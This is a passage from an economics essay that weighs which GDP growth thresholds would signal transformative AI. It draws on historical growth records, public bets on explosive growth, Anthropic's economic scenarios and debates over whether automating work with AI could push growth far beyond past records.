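| Any country | 20% | Ireland 2015; Macau 2010; Guyana 2020–2024 | Guyana 2019–2024; Libya in the 1960s | Libya in the 1960s |
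| Any country | 30% | Equatorial Guinea 1997; Guyana 2020 and 2022–2024 | Guyana 2019–2024 | Equatorial Guinea 1995–2005 |
| United States | 10% | 1941–1943 | 1939–1944 | None |
| United States | 15% | 1941–1943 | None (14.0% in 1939–1944) | None |
| United States | 20% or 30% | None (18.9% in 1942) | None | None |
| World | 10% or more | None (6.7% in 2021) | None | None (5–5.5% in the ten years to 1973) |

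Because of oil, one small country has passed even the hardest test in the table. Equatorial Guinea's output rose more than twentyfold in the ten years from 1995, an average of well over 30% a year, according to current World Bank figures, which are less reliable than most. Guyana could soon pass it too. Its output rose 6.5-fold in the six years to 2025. Even if output stayed at that level until 2029, growth since 2019 would average 20.5% a year over ten years. To average 30%, Guyana would have to grow by 20.8% a year from 2026 to 2029, the same rate its government expects for 2026.

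Measuring growth from the previous year instead of the previous peak would add many more false positives for individual countries. Bosnia, Rwanda, Kuwait and Libya would all pass 30% in a single year after their wars, and West Germany would average more than 15% a year over the five years from 1946. World growth would still produce no false positives at a 10% threshold.

The American rows also assume that only the United States is the frontier. Ireland had one of the highest measured incomes in the world in 2015, so a test that applied to any rich country would have given a false positive that year even with a 20% threshold.

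### How large should the margin be?

A threshold just above the record is not safe, because growth could cross it without AI. Suppose every year is equally likely to have the fastest growth. The chance that the fastest of *n* past years and *m* future years lies in the future is then *m* ÷ (*n* + *m*). The world has 75 annual growth rates from 1951 to 2025, so the chance that at least one of the 17 years from 2026 to 2042 beats them all is 17 ÷ 92, or 18%. The true chance is probably lower, because world population now grows only about half as fast as it did in the record years.

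This calculation does not estimate how large a new record would be. The latest record, set in 2021, beat the previous one by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The causes of ordinary growth are a better guide to how much higher it could go. The allowances below are rough judgments, and adding them to the record gives the lowest safe threshold.

| Economy and period | Record | Allowance for a new record | Allowance for measurement error | Lowest safe threshold |
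|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, one year | 6.7% | 1.4 | 1 | about 9% |
| World, ten years | 5.5% | 2 | 1 | about 8.5% |
| United States, one year | 18.9% | 1 | 2 | about 22% |
| United States, one year, excluding 1941–1943 | 8.8% | 1 | 2 | about 12% |
| United States, five years | 14.0% | 1 | 1 | about 16% |
| United States, ten years of peace | 4.9% | 1 | 1 | about 7% |
| Country with at least 10 million people, ten years | 12% | 2 | 1 | about 15% |

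For the world, the allowance for a new record covers the extreme case of every follower country growing by 10% a year. World growth would then reach 8.1% after ten years and average 7.5% over the decade, with countries weighted by their output at common international prices. Nothing close to this has happened, so 9% is already a cautious threshold. The extra point for measurement is roughly the gap Guthmann found between methods of calculating GDP.

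The American one-year record was set during a war that began with 14.6% of workers unemployed. An economy near full employment could not repeat it, so one percentage point is a generous allowance for a new record. Measurement is a bigger problem, because different editions of the official statistics put average growth in 1940–1943 anywhere from 14.1% to 18.2%, about two points either side of the middle. The 8.8% figure for the United States outside those three years is from 1940, when rearmament was just starting.

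Among countries with at least 10 million people, the record is 12%, the top of the range for the best East Asian decades. A poor country starting today might beat Japan by one or two percentage points. A ten-year threshold of 15% would therefore be reasonably safe for countries of this size, but not for small oil exporters.

No threshold for one-year growth is safe for every country, because a country even smaller than Equatorial Guinea could find an even larger oil field. A test that covers small countries needs other conditions, such as growth across many industries.

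### Why a longer period allows a lower threshold

Most of the causes in the table raise output only once. If such a cause multiplies output by *M*, it adds *M*^(1/*n*) − 1 a year to average growth over *n* years. American output rose by 92% between 1939 and 1944, or 14.0% a year. It did not pass its 1944 level until 1951, so average growth over the ten years from 1939 was at most 6.8%.

Measurement errors in average annual growth also shrink over longer periods, because a mistake in the starting or final level is spread over more years. The two editions of the Penn World Table that disagreed about African growth differed five times as much over one year as over 29 years.

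A lower annual rate sustained for longer is still a demanding test. Growth of 22% in one year makes an economy 1.22 times as large, while 16% a year for five years makes it 2.1 times as large and 10% a year for ten years makes it 2.6 times as large.

For the world as a whole, a longer period lowers the safe threshold only from about 9% to 8.5%, because catch-up, the ordinary cause that could push world growth highest, can continue for decades.

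### The thresholds for world growth

Cotra's threshold of 20–30% annual growth and Davidson's of 30% both apply to the whole world. They are two to three times the safe threshold, so a false positive is very unlikely. Cotra's definition also requires AI to drive the growth, so it would exclude an ordinary boom even if one reached her threshold.

Neither definition specifies how long the growth must last. Whether it must last one year or ten would matter little at 9% and even less at 20%, because no known ordinary cause could produce even one such year for the whole world.

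The disadvantage of these thresholds is that they exclude some unprecedented growth. A world economy growing by 12% a year would double in about six years, which has never happened and which catch-up growth could not explain, but it would still fall far short of Cotra's definition.

Several people have bet money on similar thresholds. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, gives the terms of a 2023 bet between Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI could greatly speed up growth, and Ted Sanders, who thinks this very unlikely. Barnett wins if either of two things happens by 1 January 2043:

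- World real output in some year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- World primary energy consumption in some year exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.

Barnett stands to win $4,000 or lose $1,000, so the bet is worth taking if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20%. The shuffled-deck calculation gives an 18% chance of an ordinary new world growth record over the same years. If the bet had used the old record as its threshold, Barnett could have had almost the chance he needed without any help from AI. The actual threshold is 30% growth, which is far outside past experience.

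The energy condition partly protects Barnett's threshold against poor GDP statistics, since measuring energy use does not require comparing the prices of old and new products. But a transformation that used energy more efficiently might not meet that condition.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet with Barnett on output alone, staking $2,000 against $500. Both bets pay in stock market investments bought in July 2023 because, as Caplan explains, a fixed $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right. Caplan asks how world output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade, but Barnett needs only a 30% rise to win.

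Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that uses a much longer period. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise he loses $1,000.

Quadrupling output in twenty years takes growth of 7.2% a year, which is less than a quarter of the rate in Barnett's bets but still hard to reach by ordinary means. At the 1950–1973 average of 4.9%, output would grow 2.6-fold in twenty years. If every follower grew by 10% a year throughout, world output would grow 4.7-fold at common international prices and 3.6-fold at market exchange rates. Even this impossible boom would therefore meet the bet's fourfold threshold only at common international prices.

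The longer period also captures transformations that Barnett's bets miss. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year until 2029 and then by 10% a year until 2044. Output would be nearly five times its 2024 level, so Karnofsky would win, but Barnett would lose unless energy use had jumped. Karnofsky's bet also avoids relying on official statistics by letting Caplan judge whether it is plausible that real output reached the required level, though this only works if both sides trust his judgment.

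### The August 2026 bet on American growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the bet closest to today's AI debate. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $60,000 in total that American growth will explode by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it won't. At 4 to 1 odds, the first side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%.

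MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in some quarter, up to the last quarter of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year before. In symbols, with *y* for real GDP per person and *Q* for the quarter:

*y*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *y* in any quarter up to *Q* − 4

A rebound from a recession therefore doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics some day count AI systems as well.

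The bet ends as soon as the official statistics show a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. If the first figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the third official estimate for that quarter. Waiting protects them from small measurement errors, but a first figure of 16% would settle the bet even if statisticians later lowered it to 13%.

The American war economy would almost certainly have met this rule. Output per person grew by more than 15% in each year from 1941 to 1943, according to official figures. The official quarterly series does not go back that far, but output per person could not have risen by 16.6% over 1941 as a whole if it had been less than 15% above its year-earlier level in every quarter. Since output was rising quickly, the year-earlier level was also the previous peak, or close to it.

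The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, so the deciding quarter would probably have come before or just as the country began fighting. A clause excluding declared wars might therefore not have helped Moll's side. Leaving out defence spending would not fully solve the problem either, because the return to civilian production in 1946 would still show up as growth.

The result also depends on which edition of the statistics the two sides used. In the 1975 edition, growth per person in 1940–1943 averages only about 13% a year.

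The war years are therefore a clear false positive if the bet is used to define transformative AI. Another false positive is much less likely in the next seven years, because a new mobilization would have few unemployed workers to draw on. Requiring 15% annual growth over five years instead of one would exclude the war years, but the bet would take longer to settle.

More people may have joined the bet since then. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which summarizes a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, puts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other. It also gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, double the amounts in the August terms. These second-hand details are less certain than those of the original bet.

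### What a high threshold misses

Growth of 5% a year would be extraordinary for the United States. Its best peacetime decade since the 1870s averaged 4.9%, and the population was growing much faster then than it is now. Ten years at 5% instead of 2% would leave the economy a third larger, but 5% growth would not meet any of the growth thresholds above.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest annual growth of 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10–15 years, though not as a forecast. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely, and recommend thinking first about how much richer people will be. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%.

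Moll could therefore win his bet even if AI changed the world a great deal. If output per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, Americans would be 2.5 times as rich after seven years, and MacAskill would still lose. Moll and Imas cite a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. MacAskill could lose even if Amodei is right.

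In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model how different levels of AI capability and use could affect American economic growth up to 2030. They describe three scenarios and don't assign probabilities to them. In 2030, AI affects 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial scenario, and 30% in the extreme scenario, including roughly half of the tasks that office workers, managers and professionals performed in 2025.

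Their growth rates of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% are logarithmic changes, which are slightly lower than the equivalent percentage increases. A logarithmic change of 15.4% is an ordinary increase of *e*^0.154 − 1, or 16.6%. If the population grew by 0.5%, output per person would rise by about 16%, and MacAskill would win by only about one percentage point.

Korinek and colleagues call the extreme scenario's growth unprecedented, but the official figures for 1941, 1942 and 1943 are all higher. Growing that fast without a war and while unemployment rose would be new. In the scenario, 11.9% of all workers and 17.9% of those from cognitive occupations are unemployed in 2030. Growth this fast would not meet Cotra's threshold even if every country matched it. If only the United States grew this fast and the rest of the world kept growing as it did in 2025, world output would rise by about 5.6%, less than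 in 2021.

A long averaging period would also miss the extreme scenario at first, because growth picks up so late that output rises by an average of only 6.9% a year over the six years to 2030. If growth then continued at 16.6% a year, the five-year average would pass 10% about a year later.

The substantial scenario shows the problem with a high threshold more clearly, because a 10% threshold would put its economy in the same category as one where AI had made no difference. Growth would be 5.5%, compared with 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Workers' share of national income would fall from 60% to 56% in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

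The scenarios are easy to mistake for forecasts. At the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, Financial Express reported. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, while GDP would be $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $36.3 trillion in the substantial one.

Most people who study the subject expect much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The median respondent in each group expected American growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the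 medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

The respondents also forecast growth assuming rapid AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI systems outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can do the work of any freelance software engineer and can cut years of research to months or days. Even then, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole about 4%. Their general reasons for expecting growth to stay near its historical trend included slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

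The table compares these growth rates with thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20%.

| Forecast or scenario for the United States | Growth per year | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median expectation | 2.5% | None |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | None |
| Karger and colleagues, all experts, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% | None |
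| Moll and Imas, suggested baseline | 4–5% | 5% at most |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2.4% | None |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.5% | 5% |
| Amodei's prediction | 10–15% | 10% or 15% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 16.6% | 15% |

If the economists are right, AI could surpass people at most tasks without economic growth reaching even the lowest threshold in the table. Slow growth would then be poor evidence that AI had failed to advance. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Views about the rapid scenario also vary widely around the medians, so the medians do not rule out a small chance of very fast growth.

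Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, but it soon reaches growth rates that have already occurred. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the researcher Ege Erdil suggests American or world growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row as a possible sign of acceleration. World growth averaged 5–5.5% over the ten years to 1973, so ordinary postwar growth would probably have met this test. For the United States, an average of 7% a year over ten years of peace would be a better compromise. It is two percentage points above the peacetime record and would double output, but it is less than half the rate in the 2026 bet.

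Even the best threshold can detect only the changes that GDP measures. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that GDP growth tells us little about which of two possible technological futures would make people better off. GDP tracks prosperity well across countries at one time, or within a country over a few years, but he thinks the better of two possible versions of 2046 could often be the one with slower growth.

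## Do past records limit the growth that AI could bring?

In every economy on record, people have done nearly all the thinking and much of the physical work. If AI could take over both, some of what ended earlier booms would no longer apply. How useful the records are would then depend on what limits growth besides the supply of workers.

### How strange would 30% growth be?

Over the last few centuries, world growth has risen about tenfold, from roughly 0.3% a year to 3%. Davidson took this as some precedent for another tenfold rise, to 30%. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, finds the ratio misleading because it depends almost entirely on the starting rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth look plausible. From either starting rate, growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, while going from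 3% to 30% would be a rise of 27 points, which has no close precedent in history.

Jones also calculates that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, though the exact figure is 706. Americans today are about 100 times richer than the minimum a person needs to survive, so he concludes that the world would have to repeat the gains of all human history ten times over. The comparison is less extreme when counted in doublings. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings and a 706-fold rise takes 9.5, so the world would repeat its economic history about one and a half times in 25 years, which is still far outside anything on record.

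In a reply published with the review, Davidson imagines two economists talking in 1600. One suggests that growth, having already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, could rise tenfold again. The other thinks this is crazy, because at 3% the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist would have been right. Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, and uses the example only to show that a growth rate can sound absurd and still happen. But he chose a date just before growth took off. An economist who predicted in 1900 that growth would rise tenfold again would have been wrong for more than a century.

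Davidson also argues that a hundredfold rise in income would not require new kinds of products. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world's average income. If AI let everyone consume that much within 18 years, output per person would grow by about 30% a year. AI might well supply the tutors, doctors and advisers that rich people pay for, but it could not give everyone a house in central London, and some of what the rich buy is expensive because others can't have it.

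Fast growth also makes existing equipment and skills obsolete. At 30% growth, productivity would double every two and a half years, so firms would have to scrap most of their machines long before they wore out. Jones expects the owners of those machines, and the workers trained to use them, to ask governments for protection. East Asia's booms show that a society can cope with 10% growth for decades, but those countries were mostly adding new factories and had few old ones to scrap.

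### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas do not claim that fast growth is impossible. They point out that standard growth theory sets no upper limit, and that a textbook model with machines in place of workers can produce a growth explosion. Their objection is practical and covers only the next 10–15 years. They argue that double-digit growth in rich countries requires five things to be true together:

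- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, which makes technology advance explosively.

A list of conditions like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 33%. But AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate a lot of other work, so the conditions are not independent. Some of them can also fail only partly. For example, a cyberattack that destroyed 3% of output would lower growth in one year but not in the rest of the boom.

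The condition about spending has the most historical support. Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. Farming became so productive that food got cheap, and farming's share of American output fell from about half to a couple of percent. Spending generally moves towards the industries where productivity is hardest to raise, and those industries then determine how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

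The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet American economic growth has not sped up. An industry that grows by 30% a year adds 1.5 percentage points to total growth if it makes up 5% of the economy, but only 0.3 points if falling prices have reduced its share to 1%.

### What happens when workers can be built?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give three reasons why AI could raise world growth about tenfold. An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Automating many jobs quickly would itself greatly raise output. More workers would also mean more researchers, whose ideas everyone can use at once, so doubling both capital and workers would more than double output. Their assessment of the counterarguments, such as regulation and production bottlenecks, is tentative.

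The growth-accounting equation shows how important the size of the workforce is. In the earlier worked example, a country that invested 40% of its output slowed from 10.2% growth to 7%, because its workforce could not keep up with its machines. Now suppose AI can replace workers at everything, and the number of AI workers grows by 15% a year, as fast as capital, while productivity still grows by 3%:

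0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 15% + 3% = 18%

This growth speeds up instead of fading. Output now grows faster than capital, so investing the same 40% of output adds proportionally more to the capital stock each year. Growth reaches about 23% in the tenth year and 30% in the twentieth. Without productivity growth, the economy would still grow by 15% a year.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls such results a trivial consequence of letting labour drop out of the equation. This describes the mathematics fairly, but it leaves open whether AI could replace labour.

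Even if it could, fast growth would not follow automatically. AI workers are a form of capital, since they run on chips, data centres, power stations and, for physical work, robots. The table shows first-year growth in a frontier economy where AI has replaced all workers. Productivity grows by 1% a year, capital includes the AI workforce, and depreciation is 5%.

| Share of output invested | Capital worth 3 years of output | 2 years | 1 year |
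|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 6% | 16% |
| 40% | 9.3% | 16% | 36% |

Rich countries today are roughly in the top left cell, so replacing every worker at the present cost of capital would barely speed up growth. For growth to rise much, AI must also be cheap. If a machine that costs $50,000 does work worth $50,000 a year, an economy run by such machines needs capital worth only one year of output, and it could grow by 16% a year while investing no more than rich countries do now. But chips lose value much faster than buildings, and with depreciation of 15%, every figure in the table would be ten points lower.

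Labour therefore does limit growth. Removing that limit could raise growth well above the catch-up records, but only if the machines that replace people are cheap and last long enough.

### How much of the work does AI have to do?

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree most about jobs that AI cannot do. Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch, put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI can do most human work. Clancy, an economist, put it at 10–20%. They defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the average of the past century, lasting at least a decade.

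Clancy's argument draws on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventing new technology takes many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over half of them, even at unlimited speed, people still have to do the other half. The displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, doubling the number of people on each, so progress becomes twice as fast.

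The same model can explain why automation has not accelerated growth so far. If machines take over 1% of tasks every year while each remaining task becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Explosive growth would require machines to take over tasks much faster, or to take over all of them.

Besiroglu replies that tasks are rarely needed in fixed proportions, so doing more of the work AI can do can partly make up for a shortage of other work. AI workers could also become very abundant. He thinks output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if a quarter of tasks remained beyond AI.

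A simple calculation shows how far apart these views are. Suppose AI does three-quarters of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and workers all move to the remaining quarter, quadrupling the number of people doing those tasks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output rises fourfold. If they can partly replace one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output rises sixteenfold. The annual growth rate depends on how long the change takes.

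| Relation between tasks | Total rise in output | Growth if it takes 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 4-fold | 14.9% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Partial substitution | 16-fold | 32.0% | 9.7% | 2.8% |

The speed of automation matters at least as much as the relation between tasks. Even the smaller gain would mean faster growth than any large economy has recorded in peacetime if it came over a decade, while the larger one would be hard to notice in growth statistics if it were spread over a century.

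Other estimates cover an even wider range. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but total output rises by only 19%. That is less than one percentage point a year if spread over twenty years. The kind of equation used above gives 19% if tasks can hardly replace one another (an elasticity of 0.2) and no displaced worker takes up another task. Assuming that displaced workers never take up other tasks would be too pessimistic over several decades, since former farm workers did find other work.

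At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30% a year, AI must automate roughly 50–70% of tasks. The result surprised the model's builders.

Data on past automation do not settle whether past records limit the growth that AI could bring. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate that, within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, so automating more tasks raises growth over time. But in their simulations of the future, growth exceeds 20% under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others.

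Clancy's strongest evidence is that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each changed daily life while American growth per person stayed near 2%. Besiroglu answers that each of these technologies automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganize around it. A general AI could learn many jobs at once, and the computation used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. If he is right, the steady 2% resulted from slow automation and is weak evidence about the effects of faster automation. His argument leaves open whether firms can reorganize that quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, found no decisive evidence of a transformation as of July 2026.

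### Are the East Asian booms a precedent?

Besiroglu also cites double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as a reason not to dismiss growth of 20% a year. Those booms still fell far short of his definition of explosive growth. Growth of 20% a year multiplies output 6.2-fold in ten years, while 12%, the highest plausible rate for any East Asian decade, multiplies it 3.1-fold.

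The booms show that a whole society can build, retrain and move house fast enough to double its output every seven years. This counts against the idea that people and institutions cannot adapt to growth much above 2% a year. But a Korean manufacturer could buy a machine that already worked and hire someone who had run one. A frontier economy growing at the same rate would have to invent the machine first, then find out whether there was demand for its products. In the fastest peacetime decade of any frontier economy, output per person grew by only 3.5% a year.

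The most obvious limit that AI would remove is the shortage of workers, which slowed the American war economy in 1944 and East Asian industry once the farms had no more spare labour. AI that only does office work would relieve at most half of this shortage. Davidson suggests that expert AI systems could also guide less skilled people through practical jobs in real time, which would help before capable robots exist.

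Running out of methods to copy is harder to overcome, because AI would have to speed up invention. AI could do the thinking in research much faster, but research also involves waiting for results. Jones remarks that if an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, everyone would have to wait quite a while. If experiments take up half of all research time and AI reduces the other half to nothing, research goes only twice as fast. Running many experiments in parallel would help, provided that they don't depend on each other's results.

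Some limits have little to do with labour. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but as Jones notes, adding more of them doesn't get anyone to work sooner and may cause traffic jams. New power stations need sites, permits and copper. Voters can also block changes that would eliminate their jobs, although Davidson expects places with looser rules to prosper and others to copy them.

The East Asian booms are good evidence that an economy can grow around 10% a year by adopting existing technology. They do not show whether AI could develop new technology fast enough to sustain that rate, because none of these countries needed to develop new technology that quickly.

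### What does the Industrial Revolution predict?

The Industrial Revolution is the better precedent in one respect, because the leading economy itself sped up. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, uses estimates of British output per person, which grew by an average of about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then gradually accelerated and settled at about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. People often cite this roughly fifteenfold increase in the growth rate to argue that another tenfold increase is possible.

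Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading because ten times a tiny growth rate is still a low rate. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, and he finds that single years with growth ten times the long-run average were relatively common when the Industrial Revolution began. They are much rarer in the modern world. Ten times today's frontier rate would be about 20% per person, which the United States did not reach even in 1942. Nobody in a frontier economy today has lived through a year of 20% growth, whereas an English farmer in 1700 had already lived through years of growth that was fast by the standards of the following century, although such growth did not yet last.

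He then compares the acceleration with the normal variation in growth, measured by the standard deviation of annual rates. To illustrate with invented numbers, if growth typically varied by 5 percentage points from year to year before the Industrial Revolution, the lasting increase of 0.95 points was about a fifth of the normal variation. If growth today varied by 4 points, an acceleration of the same relative size would add about 0.8 points. Using the real data, Clancy estimates that a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year.

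The same historical event gives very different predictions depending on how one scales it:

| How the British acceleration carries over to a frontier economy growing at 2% | Predicted growth |
|---|---|
| Same multiple (about 15 times) | about 29% |
| Same number of percentage points (0.95) | about 3% |
| Same size relative to normal yearly variation (Clancy) | about 2.8% |

Clancy's method makes the word "unprecedented" more precise and explains why a fifteenfold rise from 0.07% is not very impressive. It is weaker as a forecast, because its prediction depends on how much growth varied from year to year before 1700. That variation came largely from harvests, wars and epidemics, and some of it probably comes from errors in the data. If the medieval records were twice as noisy, the Industrial Revolution would count as half as large an acceleration and the prediction for today would fall, even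 though nothing about AI had changed.

Growth per person also understates how much total output sped up, because before the Industrial Revolution extra food mostly supported more people at about the same standard of living. Definitions such as Davidson's use total output, which AI workers would increase much as those extra people did.

A more basic objection concerns what made growth accelerate in the past. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that growth took off because new technology let producers substitute other inputs for land, which had been the main constraint on production. Labour may be the equivalent constraint today. If so, the size of the next acceleration depends on how completely AI can replace workers, which can't be inferred from the old growth rate or its yearly variation. The essay adds that current data reveal little about how close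 such replacement is.

The arguments on both sides have changed few minds. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 forecasters with strong track records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the forecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the experts' median stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 participants each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case and still did not converge. The essay, whose author argued the sceptical side in the 2023 debate, concludes that the arguments are weak and that people mostly keep the beliefs they started with.

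Past records are probably a poor guide to growth above 15%, where nobody has data. They are more useful for growth between 3% and 10%, because several large economies have grown at such rates for decades and the records at least show what that growth required.

### What if AI speeds up catching up?

AI could break the national growth records without inventing anything, by helping poor countries adopt what rich ones already have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said he hopes growth in poor countries could reach 20% a year.

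AI might ease several obstacles that have held followers back. Much of what a firm needs to know, such as how to maintain a machine or organize a production line, is hard to get from manuals and takes years to learn. An AI adviser on every manager's phone could shorten that time. It could also help technologies spread beyond the first few firms that adopt them, which would help close the gap in how widely they are used.

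But faster learning alone would have to raise productivity by 12.8% a year to produce growth of 20%, assuming investment is 40% of output, capital is worth two years of output and labour grows by 2%. The fastest national productivity growth in the studies discussed earlier is Japan's 4.1%. Replacing workers with machines would help less in poorer countries than in rich ones, because a $50,000 machine that does the work of someone paid $5,000 a year takes ten years to pay for itself. Jones also points out that most people live in countries that have not managed to use the technologies already available, often because of how they are governed.

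The gap between rich and poor countries could even widen. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and notes that a few countries already lead in AI investment, performance and adoption. If AI raised growth mainly in the countries that host the data centres, poor countries would have more to copy but would fall further behind in the meantime.

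Suppose Amodei's hope came true anyway, and all emerging and developing economies grew by 20% a year while the rest of the world grew by 2%. World output would grow by 12.9% in the first year at common international prices, or about 9% at market exchange rates. Emerging and developing economies would, on average, reach the rich countries' income in about nine years, and the catch-up would then end. World growth would stay below 20% throughout, so it would never meet Cotra's or Davidson's thresholds, even though six-sevenths of humanity would have become as rich as people in today's advanced economies.

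A threshold for the world economy should count such a boom. The reason to exclude catch-up growth is that it can happen without AI, but judging by the record so far, growth of 20% across the developing world could not. The boom would not show that AI can push the frontier forward, or that fast growth would continue once poorer countries had caught up. A separate threshold for the United States or another frontier economy can test that.

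Slower growth would be harder to attribute to AI. If a country of 100 million people grew by 11% a year for a decade with AI advisers in every ministry and factory, its growth figures would look like China's before 2010. Researchers could not tell from those figures how much of the growth was due to AI. They would have to compare firms or regions that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not.
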